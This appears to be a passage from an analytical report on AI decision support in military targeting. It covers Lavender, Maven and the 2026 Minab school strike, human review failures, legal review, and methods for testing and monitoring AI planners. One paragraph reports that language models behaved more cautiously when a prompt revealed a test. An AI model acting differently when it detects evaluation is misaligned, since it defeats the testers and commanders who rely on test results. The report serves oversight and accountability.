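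The twenty-second review was also partly a staffing choice. Ten reviewers working eight hours a day could have spent two minutes on each of the 37,000 people in just over 15 days. Two minutes might not have been enough, but it would have given a reviewer time to ask who was using the phone now.

The officers also said that in the first weeks the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter whom Lavender had marked, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. Such allowances do more harm when targets are misidentified. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes on family homes, each killing the target and five relatives. If 10% of the targets are civilians, ten strikes kill 60 civilians for no military advantage. Reviewers who caught half of those mistakes would prevent 30 of these deaths.

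In a statement to the Guardian, the Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and that its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected advantage and civilian harm.

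Both accounts include a human check but disagree about what it involved. The military could have required an independent examination while some officers spent 20 seconds on it. Six sources can't establish how common such short reviews were, and the military's description of its procedures doesn't show whether officers followed them. Outsiders can't settle this without logs of review times and rejections.

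The evidence for the casualty allowances is stronger. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on October 7, 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged that it had changed its rules after the Hamas attack that day, but said its forces acted lawfully. This evidence is about what commanders allowed and does not depend on how Lavender worked.

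### Maven in Syria and Somalia

During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound at Barisha, Syria, US forces attacked a vehicle that Maven had detected. The case shows how a correct detection can lead to a disputed strike. *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation (Shabibi, 2026), reports that the vehicle was about 300 metres from the raid and that most US surveillance was focused on the compound. The commander therefore probably had little information beyond Maven's detection.

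The US military rejected the survivor's account. An NPR investigation then led to a second Pentagon review, but the Pentagon never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

Even if that account is entirely right, the program correctly detected a vehicle. A reviewer who checked only whether the detection was accurate would have approved it. To protect the men inside, someone had to ask why the vehicle was considered hostile and whether the men could have been driving home when they approached the raid.

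Maven has also been less accurate than people at recognising objects in images. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data, reported in 2024, that put Maven's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. On those figures, a reviewer who simply accepted Maven's labels would be right less often than one who looked at the images independently. The software has presumably improved since then.

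The record from Somalia is longer but doesn't clearly test review, because deaths per strike rose after both Maven's arrival and a loosening of the strike rules. Looser rules alone could produce such a rise. For example, if reviewers reject eight in ten proposals with civilians nearby under a strict rule but only four in ten under a looser one, three times as many of those strikes will go ahead, even if the machine detects everything perfectly.

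Shabibi reports that the developers first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known US wars of the time. If commanders there faced less scrutiny, that would be another reason for higher civilian casualties, unrelated to the software's accuracy.

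### The school at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The school was next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, between 170 and 264 pupils were there for morning lessons.

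Just Security describes three strikes. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents, and the second missile hit that room. But a UN fact-finding mission counted two missiles. In *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (95.5 WSB, 2026), the Associated Press could confirm only that at least one US missile had hit the school, and listed the number of munitions as an open question.

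The death toll is also uncertain.

| Who gives the figure | Reported deaths |
|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as CNN reports them | 168 children and 14 adults |
| Iranian state media, as the Associated Press reports them | 168 people, most of them children |
| Just Security | At least 165, including pupils, teachers and parents |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157, including 123 children |

The CNN figures come from Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, and the Associated Press figure comes from NPR's *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran* (2026). The two news organisations seem to have read the Iranian number differently, one as the number of children killed and the other as the total killed. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports the UN mission's lower count. There is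 no complete public list of the dead, but according to every source, most were children.

Planners had mistaken the school for part of a military base, and the missiles hit where they were aimed. Amnesty International UK found evidence that guided weapons had directly struck the school and 12 structures in the neighbouring IRGC compound. The UN mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", according to NPR.

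### How the old label survived

The school building was once inside the base, and satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the rest of the base, and the school had its own entrances. Just Security adds that the watchtowers were gone and the asphalt had a sports field painted on it. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and playground markings, according to Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main intelligence agency, still labelled the building as military in 2026.

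An analyst had noticed the changes as early as 2019. Torpey cites Bloomberg's report that the analyst recorded remarks in a system not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting, and that the people who prepared the strike never received them. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) mentions a separate surveillance tool that picked up the changes. This may be the same system. The Decoder reports that the DIA was also late moving to a newer database.

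Public sources could have exposed the error too. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. An analyst with a reason to doubt the label could have corrected it in minutes by searching online.

Several safeguards should have supplied that reason. The site was a fixed target on a list that US Central Command had built over decades. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor article citing former officials and people familiar with the campaign, describes the usual process. Military lawyers examine the list, and people look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone did so for the Minab site.

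Legal review could not make up for stale intelligence. Just Security points out that a lawyer working from the DIA's label would not have found the basic error. The lawyer could have correctly concluded that an IRGC facility was a lawful target. If planners had followed the image-age limits in the Joint Chiefs' 2015 instruction, whoever examined the image would have had a fair chance of recognising a school.

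If CNN's sources are right, some warnings reached the people choosing targets. Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed warnings in databases that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date, and approved the strikes anyway. Two sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. According to The New Arab, the alerts were inside the Pentagon's target-development platform.

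This is more serious than a missed note, because someone would have had to decide to go ahead despite a known problem. It also weakens Albergotti's suggestion that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target, since an alert about old data would have been a reason even if it didn't mention a school. But the claim comes from unnamed sources, and it is not public whether every reviewer saw the alert for this site.

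US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said the pace reduced the time for further checks. The pace only partly explains the failure, because the Minab site was not a fleeting target. If getting a recent image and searching the internet took an analyst one hour per site, checking 1,000 sites would take 125 eight-hour shifts, or five days for 25 analysts. Planners had kept the Minab site on a list for years, so they could have done these checks before the war or left the unchecked sites for later.

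### People, software or both

Within weeks, officials were attributing the strike to people. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a March 11 New York Times report in which officials said new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The same day, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post story in which a US official and a person familiar with the targeting confirmed that an initial inquiry pointed to US responsibility. The Post reported that an intelligence error on the target list was the likely cause.

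A week later, Albergotti reported that his sources blamed the people who gather intelligence, study satellite photographs and build target lists. He argued that AI would be unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than human-led systems. He added that a closer look at the images or an internet search might have prevented the strike.

Bloomberg's account in September was less favourable to the software. As Torpey summarises it, officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review cited bad intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by the software company Palantir. Staff entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on target lists took minutes instead of the hours it had once taken.

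Some users reportedly expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, although it isn't clear why. This resembles the errors of omission in the flight experiment. If reviewers think a program will warn them about stale data, they may take the absence of a warning as evidence that the data are current and check less carefully, even if the program has given them no false information.

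A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data. These statements address whether Maven malfunctioned, but investigators reportedly objected to how people relied on it.

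The two accounts can be reconciled. As Semafor's sources said, people created the false label and failed to correct it for about ten years. The software then helped turn that label into a recommendation quickly, which left less time to check it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes the same argument. Just Security warned that a tool like Maven might have made an old mistake look like the result of confident analysis.

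The strike might have happened without Maven. The mistaken bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, reportedly caused by an outdated map, involved no modern AI. The available reports don't show what would have happened at Minab under a slower process. They do show that the kind of capable AI Albergotti describes, which would have compared images and searched the internet, was not being used to protect this school. A program that can find errors doesn't help if nobody uses it to check targets, or if commanders can ignore what it finds.

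The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that decision support systems include functions that flag the age of data and prompt further verification. It treats failing to configure them properly as a failure to take feasible precautions. The claim that these functions exist fits CNN's report of alerts better than Palantir's description of its role, but the alerts may have been in a different part of the targeting system. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature had already caught some anomalies.

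David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. EconoTimes notes that this was his own assessment. Bloomberg did not report that Maven had ordered or carried out the strike. If Petraeus is right, the safeguard that militaries promise, a person making the final decision, was in place at Minab and failed.

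### The review after the strike

After a strike, US analysts normally assess the damage in three stages. Cohen reports that they completed the first two for Minab within a week. Those stages covered basic questions, such as whether the missiles had hit the intended target, and indicated that the United States was responsible. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, study all the relevant images and intelligence to explain more fully what happened.

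CNN's sources called that omission unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that a separate investigation, led from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at once. One of CNN's sources said they could have. An independent inquiry may well be better for establishing fault, but it does less to help commanders who are still choosing targets from the same databases, especially since Central Command reportedly let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned.

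The investigator submitted findings in April. The US official attributed the later delay to a need to examine failures going back years. EconoTimes reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November midterm elections. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had not released the findings by November 26. The allegation of over-reliance on Maven therefore rests on unnamed people's descriptions of an unpublished document.

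President Trump first blamed Iran. By July he accepted that old intelligence or a US mistake might have been the cause, but doubted that any report could be conclusive. The UN mission, which had no access to the Pentagon's findings, concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

### What reviewers would have needed

Before the strike at Minab, an analyst had seen the new walls, and information in a database had reportedly been flagged as old. The process failed between the discovery of these warning signs and the approval. Adding another reviewer at the end would not have helped if that person saw the same label and had the same few minutes.

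The three best-known cases called for different evidence.

| Case | What the reviewer reportedly relied on | What might have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender | The machine's mark and the target's sex | Who was using the phone, and what the person did for the armed group |
| Barisha | A vehicle near a raid | Signs of who was inside and where they were going |
| Minab | An old military label | A recent image, the 2019 note or a public map |

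Human review did remove some errors. According to the officers, checking a target's sex would have excluded women whom Lavender had marked. In another case, from 2026, Torpey reports that US forces nearly boarded a Chinese-flagged ship after a special operations analyst's chatbot hallucinated that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran.

The simplest way to help a reviewer is to show the date when the site was last observed, not the date when its database entry was last updated. If a screen showed "last checked against an image in 2013" beside "IRGC facility", the reviewer would be more likely to ask whether the label was still correct. The reviewer would also need to see any notes about the site from other systems.

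Too many warnings can be nearly as bad as none. Suppose 400 of 1,000 sites carry an alert that their data are old. A commander in a hurry may dismiss all 400 together, including the one for a school. The Decoder describes a more specific check, in which software compares targets with public maps and sends anomalies to a person. If that produced 12 alerts, each naming a school or clinic on the site, a reviewer could examine every one before the first launch. The map check would miss places that the maps omit, so it could supplement the check for old data but not replace it.

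Reviewers also need the authority to stop a strike, and the default should be to check. If an unresolved alert automatically removed a site from the first day's list, a commander who wanted it back would have to ask someone to look at the building. A delay at Minab would have had little downside, because a fixed compound would still have been there the next day.

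## How a planner can be tested before use and monitored afterwards

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances". This legal review is a government's first chance to keep an unreliable machine planner out of use, but it applies only if the planner counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare.

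### Whether legal review covers planners

A program that writes target lists doesn't injure anyone by itself, so it is hard to call a weapon. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that it is a means of warfare, commonly defined as equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. States already review more than weapons. An ICRC blog post (2022) gives mine-clearance vehicles as an example and says many states now review cyber tools. Under Buchan's test, software that maps terrain or helps pilots navigate needs no review, but software that processes information for targeting does, even if a person makes the final decision. Lavender would therefore need review.

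Blanchard and Bruun, however, think it is unclear how far Article 36 applies to decision support, especially to components such as a single piece of critical software, and they note that states have not addressed the question systematically. By their account, the ICRC wants reviews of systems built into weapon platforms and systems that influence how forces use weapons.

Buchan's test seems more practical because it depends on what the software does, not on where its developer installs it. Buchan holds that surveillance software developed for the police needs a review as soon as a state sees a military use for it. By the same reasoning, the test could also cover a general-purpose commercial language model once a military staff decides to use it to summarise intelligence about targets.

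Many states may not carry out reviews. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to do so, although more than 170 have joined the Protocol. The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems as a matter of policy, but not means of warfare in general, so the policy covers software only if it is an integral part of a weapon. Buchan would include all of Iron Dome, Israel's air-defence system, because it runs without a break from detecting a rocket to intercepting it. A planner that sends its list to an analyst probably falls outside the US policy.

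It is unclear whether Israel reviews its weapons. Buchan lists it among the states that do, while *JUSTICE* reports that Israel has not adopted review procedures, unlike the United States, which adopted them without joining the Protocol. Governments usually keep their reviews secret, so outsiders can't easily tell which account is right.

A state that buys a planner must carry out its own review and can't rely on the seller's assurances or another state's findings. Britain reviews even equipment that an ally already uses. Article 36 allows a committee, an official or even a commander with a legal adviser to conduct the review, but Buchan doubts that a commander in the field would have the technical knowledge, or the access to engineers, needed to review AI.

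Reviewers judge the normal or expected use of a system, not its possible misuse. For a planner, expected use should include the pace at which analysts work. If a force expects analysts to approve a target every 20 seconds, a review that assumes they examine each target carefully has not assessed the expected use.

A reviewer can't know in advance all the circumstances that determine whether a particular attack is proportionate, so the reviewer can attach conditions to an approval. Buchan imagines an armed vehicle that distinguishes fighters from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately otherwise. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which the vehicle is accurate. Similarly, a reviewer might approve a planner's evacuation reports only for areas where the power is on and the mobile network is working.

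### Reviewing again after an update

Developers may update a planner every few weeks. Buchan thinks a state must repeat its review only after a material change, such as altering a program that defends the state's own networks so that it attacks the enemy's, and not after a change like making a drone lighter to save fuel. Australia's official guide goes further, extending reviews across the whole life of an autonomous weapon. In a 2016 statement, Britain promised another review after any change in a system's use or capability.

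With language models, it is hard to tell in advance which changes are material. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Brian Hudson notes that in 2026 Palantir faced the task of removing Anthropic's technology from Maven. A replacement model might make different mistakes even if users see the same screen. In *WARBENCH*, compressing small models, which can seem like a purely technical change, made their plans comply with the law much less often.

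A force could run the same set of cases after every update to the planner and reopen the legal review if the results change. Lawyers would then not have to examine every minor fix, but the tests would miss any change in behaviour that none of the cases covers.

### US testing rules in late 2026

The best-known US rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers only weapon systems, so it doesn't appear to apply to a separate planner. It may well apply to the experimental programs that connect decision support directly to a weapon's fire controls. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, which have other policies, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

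Extending the directive to planners might change less than it seems. Breaking Defense reported after the 2023 revision that apparently no weapon had been required to go through the directive's senior review, either because none had met the criteria or because officials had granted waivers. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need, when commanders are also most likely to want a new planner.

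In June, President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive by early September and a review of it every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). By early December, no revised text appears to have become public. The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI, and called for a plan that includes an AI test range, if money is available. It covers more than weapons, so those methods could apply to planners.

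The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. A planner that reports evacuations accurately in one war and poorly in the next is reliable in the first but not robust. The White House also wants to stop companies from materially modifying an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help testers, who can't retest an update they don't know about. But the memorandum also directs agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay", which could limit the time for thorough testing.

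A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision and asked how the Pentagon would limit them if the new text shortened testing or reduced human judgment. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, assesses a policy that places accountability in the military chain of command and not with external regulators, so the organisation that wants a planner would also judge whether it had passed its tests.

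Dorsey and Bo have urged regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons, and Congress has begun to do so. Hudson reports that the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that support or materially influence planning, target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to attack. That wording would clearly cover machine planners, but it would not in itself specify which tests they must pass.

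### Testing forecasts

Forecasts are the easiest output to test, because a tester can compare them with what happened. The tester has to record each forecast before anyone knows the outcome, and keep the bad ones in the record.

A tester can have the planner estimate the number of people in a building as a range that should have a 90% chance of containing the true number. Observers then count the people. Over 200 buildings, about 180 ranges should contain the true number. If only 140 do, the ranges are too narrow, and a commander who relies on them will underestimate how bad a strike could be. Even a result of 180 can be misleading, because if all 20 misses are among 40 village buildings, only half the ranges for villages contain the true number.

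A tester can detect gross overconfidence with 40 independent checks. If a planner gives its evacuation claims 95% confidence, the tester can check 40 of them and pass the planner if no more than five prove false. A planner that is right 95% of the time then has about a 99% chance of passing, and one that is right 75% of the time has about a 4% chance. Telling 95% accuracy from 90% takes roughly 300 checks if the tester wants a 95% chance of the right result in either case.

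Casualty forecasts need to be checked against outcomes in the same way, but investigators have to establish those outcomes on the ground at a random sample of strikes, because the usual counts miss too many people.

### Planting errors in plans

To test how well a program judges precautions, testers can take plans that experts have checked thoroughly and put mistakes into some of them. They might replace a recent image with an old one, remove a clinic from the no-strike list or link a claim to a report that doesn't support it. Some plans must stay unaltered to reveal false alarms, because a program that flagged every plan would catch every mistake without being useful.

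Here is an invented result:

| Planted error | Number planted | Number caught |
|---|---|---|
| Protected site missing from the no-strike list | 25 | 25 |
| Figure with no source | 25 | 25 |
| Report that does not support the claim | 25 | 24 |
| Record that is out of date | 25 | 16 |

The program caught 90% of the errors overall but missed more than a third of the out-of-date records, the kind of error behind the Minab strike. The test included only 25 out-of-date records, so the true share the program would catch could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 80%.

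Testers should run the exercise first with the program alone and then with the staff who will use it, working at wartime pace. A program that catches 90% of errors might leave the staff no better off if they stop looking for the other 10%.

The method can also give a rough estimate of how many errors the plans contained besides the planted ones. Suppose reviewers find 45 of 50 planted errors, or 90%, and also find nine genuine errors that the experts had overlooked. The plans then probably contained about ten genuine errors, with about one still to be found. This assumes that genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones. They are often harder to find, so the tester should treat the estimate as a minimum.

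### Consistency tests for proportionality

Experts disagree about whether expected civilian harm is excessive, so in most cases testers can't mark a planner's judgment right or wrong. They can instead change one fact at a time and check whether the judgment moves in a direction that must be wrong. This method adapts two of the tests that researchers have used on officers and academics, sensitivity and robustness.

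| Change to the case | Result that counts as a failure |
|---|---|
| The strike would kill more civilians | The planner finds it more acceptable |
| The target matters less | The planner finds it more acceptable |
| "Civilians" becomes "unidentified people" | The planner finds it more acceptable, although the law presumes they are civilians |
| Two fictional countries swap names | The judgment changes |
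| The same facts come in a different order | The judgment changes |

When testers change an irrelevant detail in a case, they have to keep everything else the same, and lawyers should confirm that the detail really is irrelevant. The date of a strike, for example, may matter if it falls in the school holidays.

A language model can give different answers to the same case, so a tester has to run each version of a case many times and compare the percentages. For example, a model might call a strike acceptable in 40% of runs, whether the case mentions five civilian deaths or six. If the tester runs each version only once, there is a 24% chance (60% × 40%) that the model rejects the strike with five deaths and accepts it with six, which would look as if the extra death made the strike more acceptable. A planner this inconsistent is also unsuitable for advising on life-and-death decisions, whatever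 the comparison shows.

A program that approves every strike would pass every test in the table, so the tester also needs cases on which nearly all officers agree, such as a strike that would kill 50 civilians to destroy one replaceable truck. A planner could get those right and still allow far too much harm in less clear cases. Failure on these tests is therefore a good reason to reject a planner, but the tests can't establish that it judges excessive harm soundly.

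Test cases should look like ordinary work. Language models were much less likely to start a war when the prompt mentioned that the scenario was a test, so a planner that detects a test may behave better during it than in actual use.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose a planner gets through a test without a single error. If its true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of a clean result in *n* cases is

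(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A planner with an error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 test cases without an error. If a planner does complete them without an error, the tester can rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the number of cases needed is 3 divided by the error rate to be ruled out.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no errors | Errors in 13,500 strikes at that rate |
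|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 | 135 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 14 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | 1 or 2 |

The last column is based on the reported number of US strikes in Iran, with one chance of error per strike. Finding no errors in 300 test cases is still compatible with more than a hundred errors in a campaign of that size. If the test turns up one error, ruling out a 1% error rate takes about 475 cases instead of about 300.

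The calculation also depends on the cases being independent. If testers write ten versions of each of 30 sites, and the planner tends to get all ten right or all ten wrong, the effective sample size is closer to 30 than to 300. A result with no errors then rules out only error rates above about 10%.

Rare errors are even harder to detect, because the test may not include any cases that could cause them. If one site in 1,000 is a school with an old military label, a random sample of 300 sites has a 74% chance of containing none. A better test uses 300 sites that have changed from military to civilian use. If the planner misses none, the tester can conclude that it misses fewer than 1% of such sites. If one site in 1,000 has changed, that means fewer than one missed site per 100,000 sites overall.

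That conclusion can quickly become outdated in a war. Displaced families move into empty barracks and schools reopen in abandoned offices, so the share of changed sites might rise to one in 50. The limit then rises to one missed site in 5,000, even if the planner works as well as before. The planner may also perform worse, because enemies adapt. Buchan describes attackers altering a school bus so that an AI system classifies it as a military vehicle.

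Frequent updates also make it harder to show that a planner's error rate is low. If a force installs a new version every month and can check 300 cases a month, it can at best show that the current version's error rate is below 1%, and by then the next version is about to replace it. It will never have direct evidence that any version's error rate is below 0.1%. It can combine results across versions only if it assumes that the updates changed nothing important.

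Human Rights Watch argues that AI systems are hard to test by traditional methods and that simulations and formal methods can assess them only in part. Buchan argues that without a technical explanation of why a system distinguishes civilians well, a good test record may be "more luck than judgement". A large, independent sample makes pure luck unlikely. But it can't show that the planner will do equally well in conditions the sample left out, so monitoring has to continue once the planner is in use.

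Tests of this size are expensive. If an analyst needs a day to establish the right answer for one case, 3,000 cases take a dozen analysts about a year. A large military can afford that, and smaller allies could share the work. The testers can reuse the cases for later versions of the planner, as long as developers don't train on them.

### Showing dates, keeping logs and checking for drift

Once a planner is in use, the simplest control is to show a source and a date of last observation beside every fact. Logs also let investigators reconstruct a decision. Blanchard and Bruun explain that decision support can make it hard to trace why a system produced an output and who relied on it, and they include audit trails among the measures from the debate on autonomous weapons that also apply to decision support. A useful log would record the planner's version, the data it used, its output, the documents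 the reviewer opened, the time spent, any changes and the reasons for the decision. If the log held only the planner's recommendation and an officer's approval, an investigator couldn't tell whether the officer had reviewed the recommendation carefully.

Staff can use the same logs to detect a drop in accuracy. Suppose a planner's evacuation claims fall from 95% to 75% accuracy when the war moves to a new city. Fifty strikes a day rely on those claims, and staff send someone to check ten of them at random each day. After four days they have 40 checks, enough to detect the drop with the test described earlier, but 200 strikes have already gone ahead, about 50 of them on occupied blocks. If they check 40 claims a day, they can detect the drop after one day, when 50 strikes have gone ahead, about 12 of them on occupied blocks. Monitoring therefore needs the most staff at the start of a campaign,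 when they are busiest.

Governments are reluctant to publish any of this. Buchan accepts that states can have legitimate security reasons to keep legal reviews secret, and an enemy who knew a planner's weak points could exploit them. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by the campaign group Article 36, calls for states to be transparent about the targeting functions they use and any resulting harm. A government could meet part of that demand by publishing its test procedures, sample sizes and overall error rates while keeping the test cases secret. France has already proposed that states exchange information on how they conduct legal reviews.

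### Abstention and limits on tempo

The staff should decide in advance when a planner must leave a field blank or refuse to rank a target. Sensible triggers include a missing record, two reports that contradict each other, an image older than the force's own limit, and conditions the legal review did not approve. If the review covered only areas with a working mobile network, a power cut should stop the evacuation reports automatically. A blank field must also hold up the plan until someone has dealt with it, or the rule will achieve little.

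Speed is the main military reason for using planners, but Blanchard and Bruun also identify it as a key source of risk, because more attacks can take place before anyone gets better information. They report warnings that decision support may weaken the user's ability to make the judgments the law requires. These warnings come from the ICRC and other experts, including a consultation the ICRC held with the Geneva Academy, a centre for humanitarian law. Blanchard and Bruun suggest checking outputs at the relevant stages of the targeting cycle and making particular people responsible for deciding how much weight those outputs deserve.

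A force can also limit tempo by setting a minimum review time and accepting only as many targets as its reviewers can handle. Ten reviewers working eight hours a day, with at least 30 minutes on each target, can review at most 160 a day. If the planner proposes 1,000, the other 840 have to wait. Reviewers could meet a minimum time by leaving a file open while they do something else, so the log should also record what they checked.

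According to the White House memorandum, earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, while competitors use it with little regard for human oversight. This objection is weaker against testing than against limits on the pace of operations, because testing before use delays a purchase but not a strike. Limits on pace can make a force miss an opportunity or endanger troops who are under fire. An exception for immediate threats would address much of that concern, and it would not need to cover fixed sites that have been on a target list for years.

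### Suspending a planner after grave harm

Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule", under which credible evidence of grave civilian harm would lead to suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and approvals, and a public explanation of the system's role. The idea comes from software engineering, where some teams stop releasing new features once a service has exceeded an agreed level of failure. By Hudson's account, the ICRC recommends reviews after operations, and retesting or suspending an AI system when concerns arise about its reliability, safety or legality, which could happen before anyone has died.

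Suspending the planner could lead to more deaths if the staff's older methods are worse. If 2% of the planner's targets are wrong, compared with 4% of those that analysts choose without it, suspending the planner doubles the number of wrong targets struck, assuming the number of strikes stays the same. A force therefore needs to measure the error rate of its older methods too, before it has to decide whether to suspend the planner. An enemy might also make false allegations to get an effective system switched off, which is presumably why Hudson asks for credible evidence.

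A narrower suspension would reduce both risks. After Minab, for example, the Pentagon could have stopped Maven from recommending any site without a recent image and left its other functions running. Instead, in March 2026, while the investigation was still under way, the Pentagon made Maven a program of record. That status is meant to secure Maven's funding and extend its use across the armed forces.

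## Who answers for an unlawful strike planned with a machine

Suspending a planner may prevent another wrongful strike, but someone must still answer for the one that happened. Suppose a commander is deciding whether to attack the workshop beside the apartment block at night. The planner's output gives 95% confidence that the residents have left and links to report 114, which describes only an order to evacuate. The commander has several hours to check the report but doesn't open it. The commander orders the strike, and 12 residents die. Responsibility depends on what the attacking force did under some branches of law and on what the commander knew under others, so they give different answers about the same deaths.

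### The state

Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for conduct that counts as its own and breaches one of its international obligations. No one needs to have intended harm unless the breached rule requires it. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a war responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, so an officer's use of a planner is the state's act, whoever wrote the software.

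The likely breach is a failure to take precautions. Opening a linked report takes a minute and the commander had hours, so the staff did not do everything feasible to verify the claim. The state would owe reparation for the deaths even if nobody could work out which officer was most at fault.

A small change in the facts could remove that responsibility. Suppose a patrol had really found the block empty that afternoon, a fresh drone image had shown nobody there, and the residents had come back unseen after dark. The staff would have done what was feasible, and the state would probably have breached nothing, even though the same 12 people would have died. If the mistake had been about the target itself, lawyers would disagree about whether an honest and reasonable error breaches the rule of distinction.

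State responsibility can also cover a failure that no single person committed. At Minab, an analyst noted that the site had changed, but the note reportedly never reached the people who prepared the strike. While each of them might have an excuse, the state's is weaker because it had the information and failed to pass it on.

Victims rarely have a court that can order the state to pay. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. In 2012 it held that states keep their immunity in foreign courts for what their armed forces do in an armed conflict. US law bars claims arising from combat in wartime.

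In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Relatives of the victims sued the US government and companies that had helped build Aegis, but a US appeals court dismissed the lawsuit. Iran brought its own case to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

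### The commander

Criminal law is much harder to apply to the workshop strike. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause incidental harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage anticipated. The Protocol prohibits harm that is merely "excessive", so an attack can be unlawful without being a crime under the Statute.

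The word "knowing" matters more than "clearly" for someone who relied on a machine. ICC judges have interpreted the Statute's general rule on knowledge as requiring near certainty that the result will follow. The commander in the workshop case believed there was a 5% chance of hitting an occupied block, which is far below that standard. A mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge, and the Statute doesn't require the mistake to be reasonable. A commander who sincerely but foolishly trusted the planner could therefore be acquitted while the state remained responsible.

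| What the commander knew and did | Is the state responsible? | Is the commander guilty under the Rome Statute? |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the report and a fresh image, both of which were misleading | Probably not | No |
| Read only the planner's summary | Probably | No |
| Knew that a quarter of such claims had proved false, and still didn't check | Yes | Probably not, because a 25% risk is far from certainty |
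| Knew that the block was full | Yes, because a daytime strike would have reduced the expected deaths | Only if the deaths were clearly excessive for this target |

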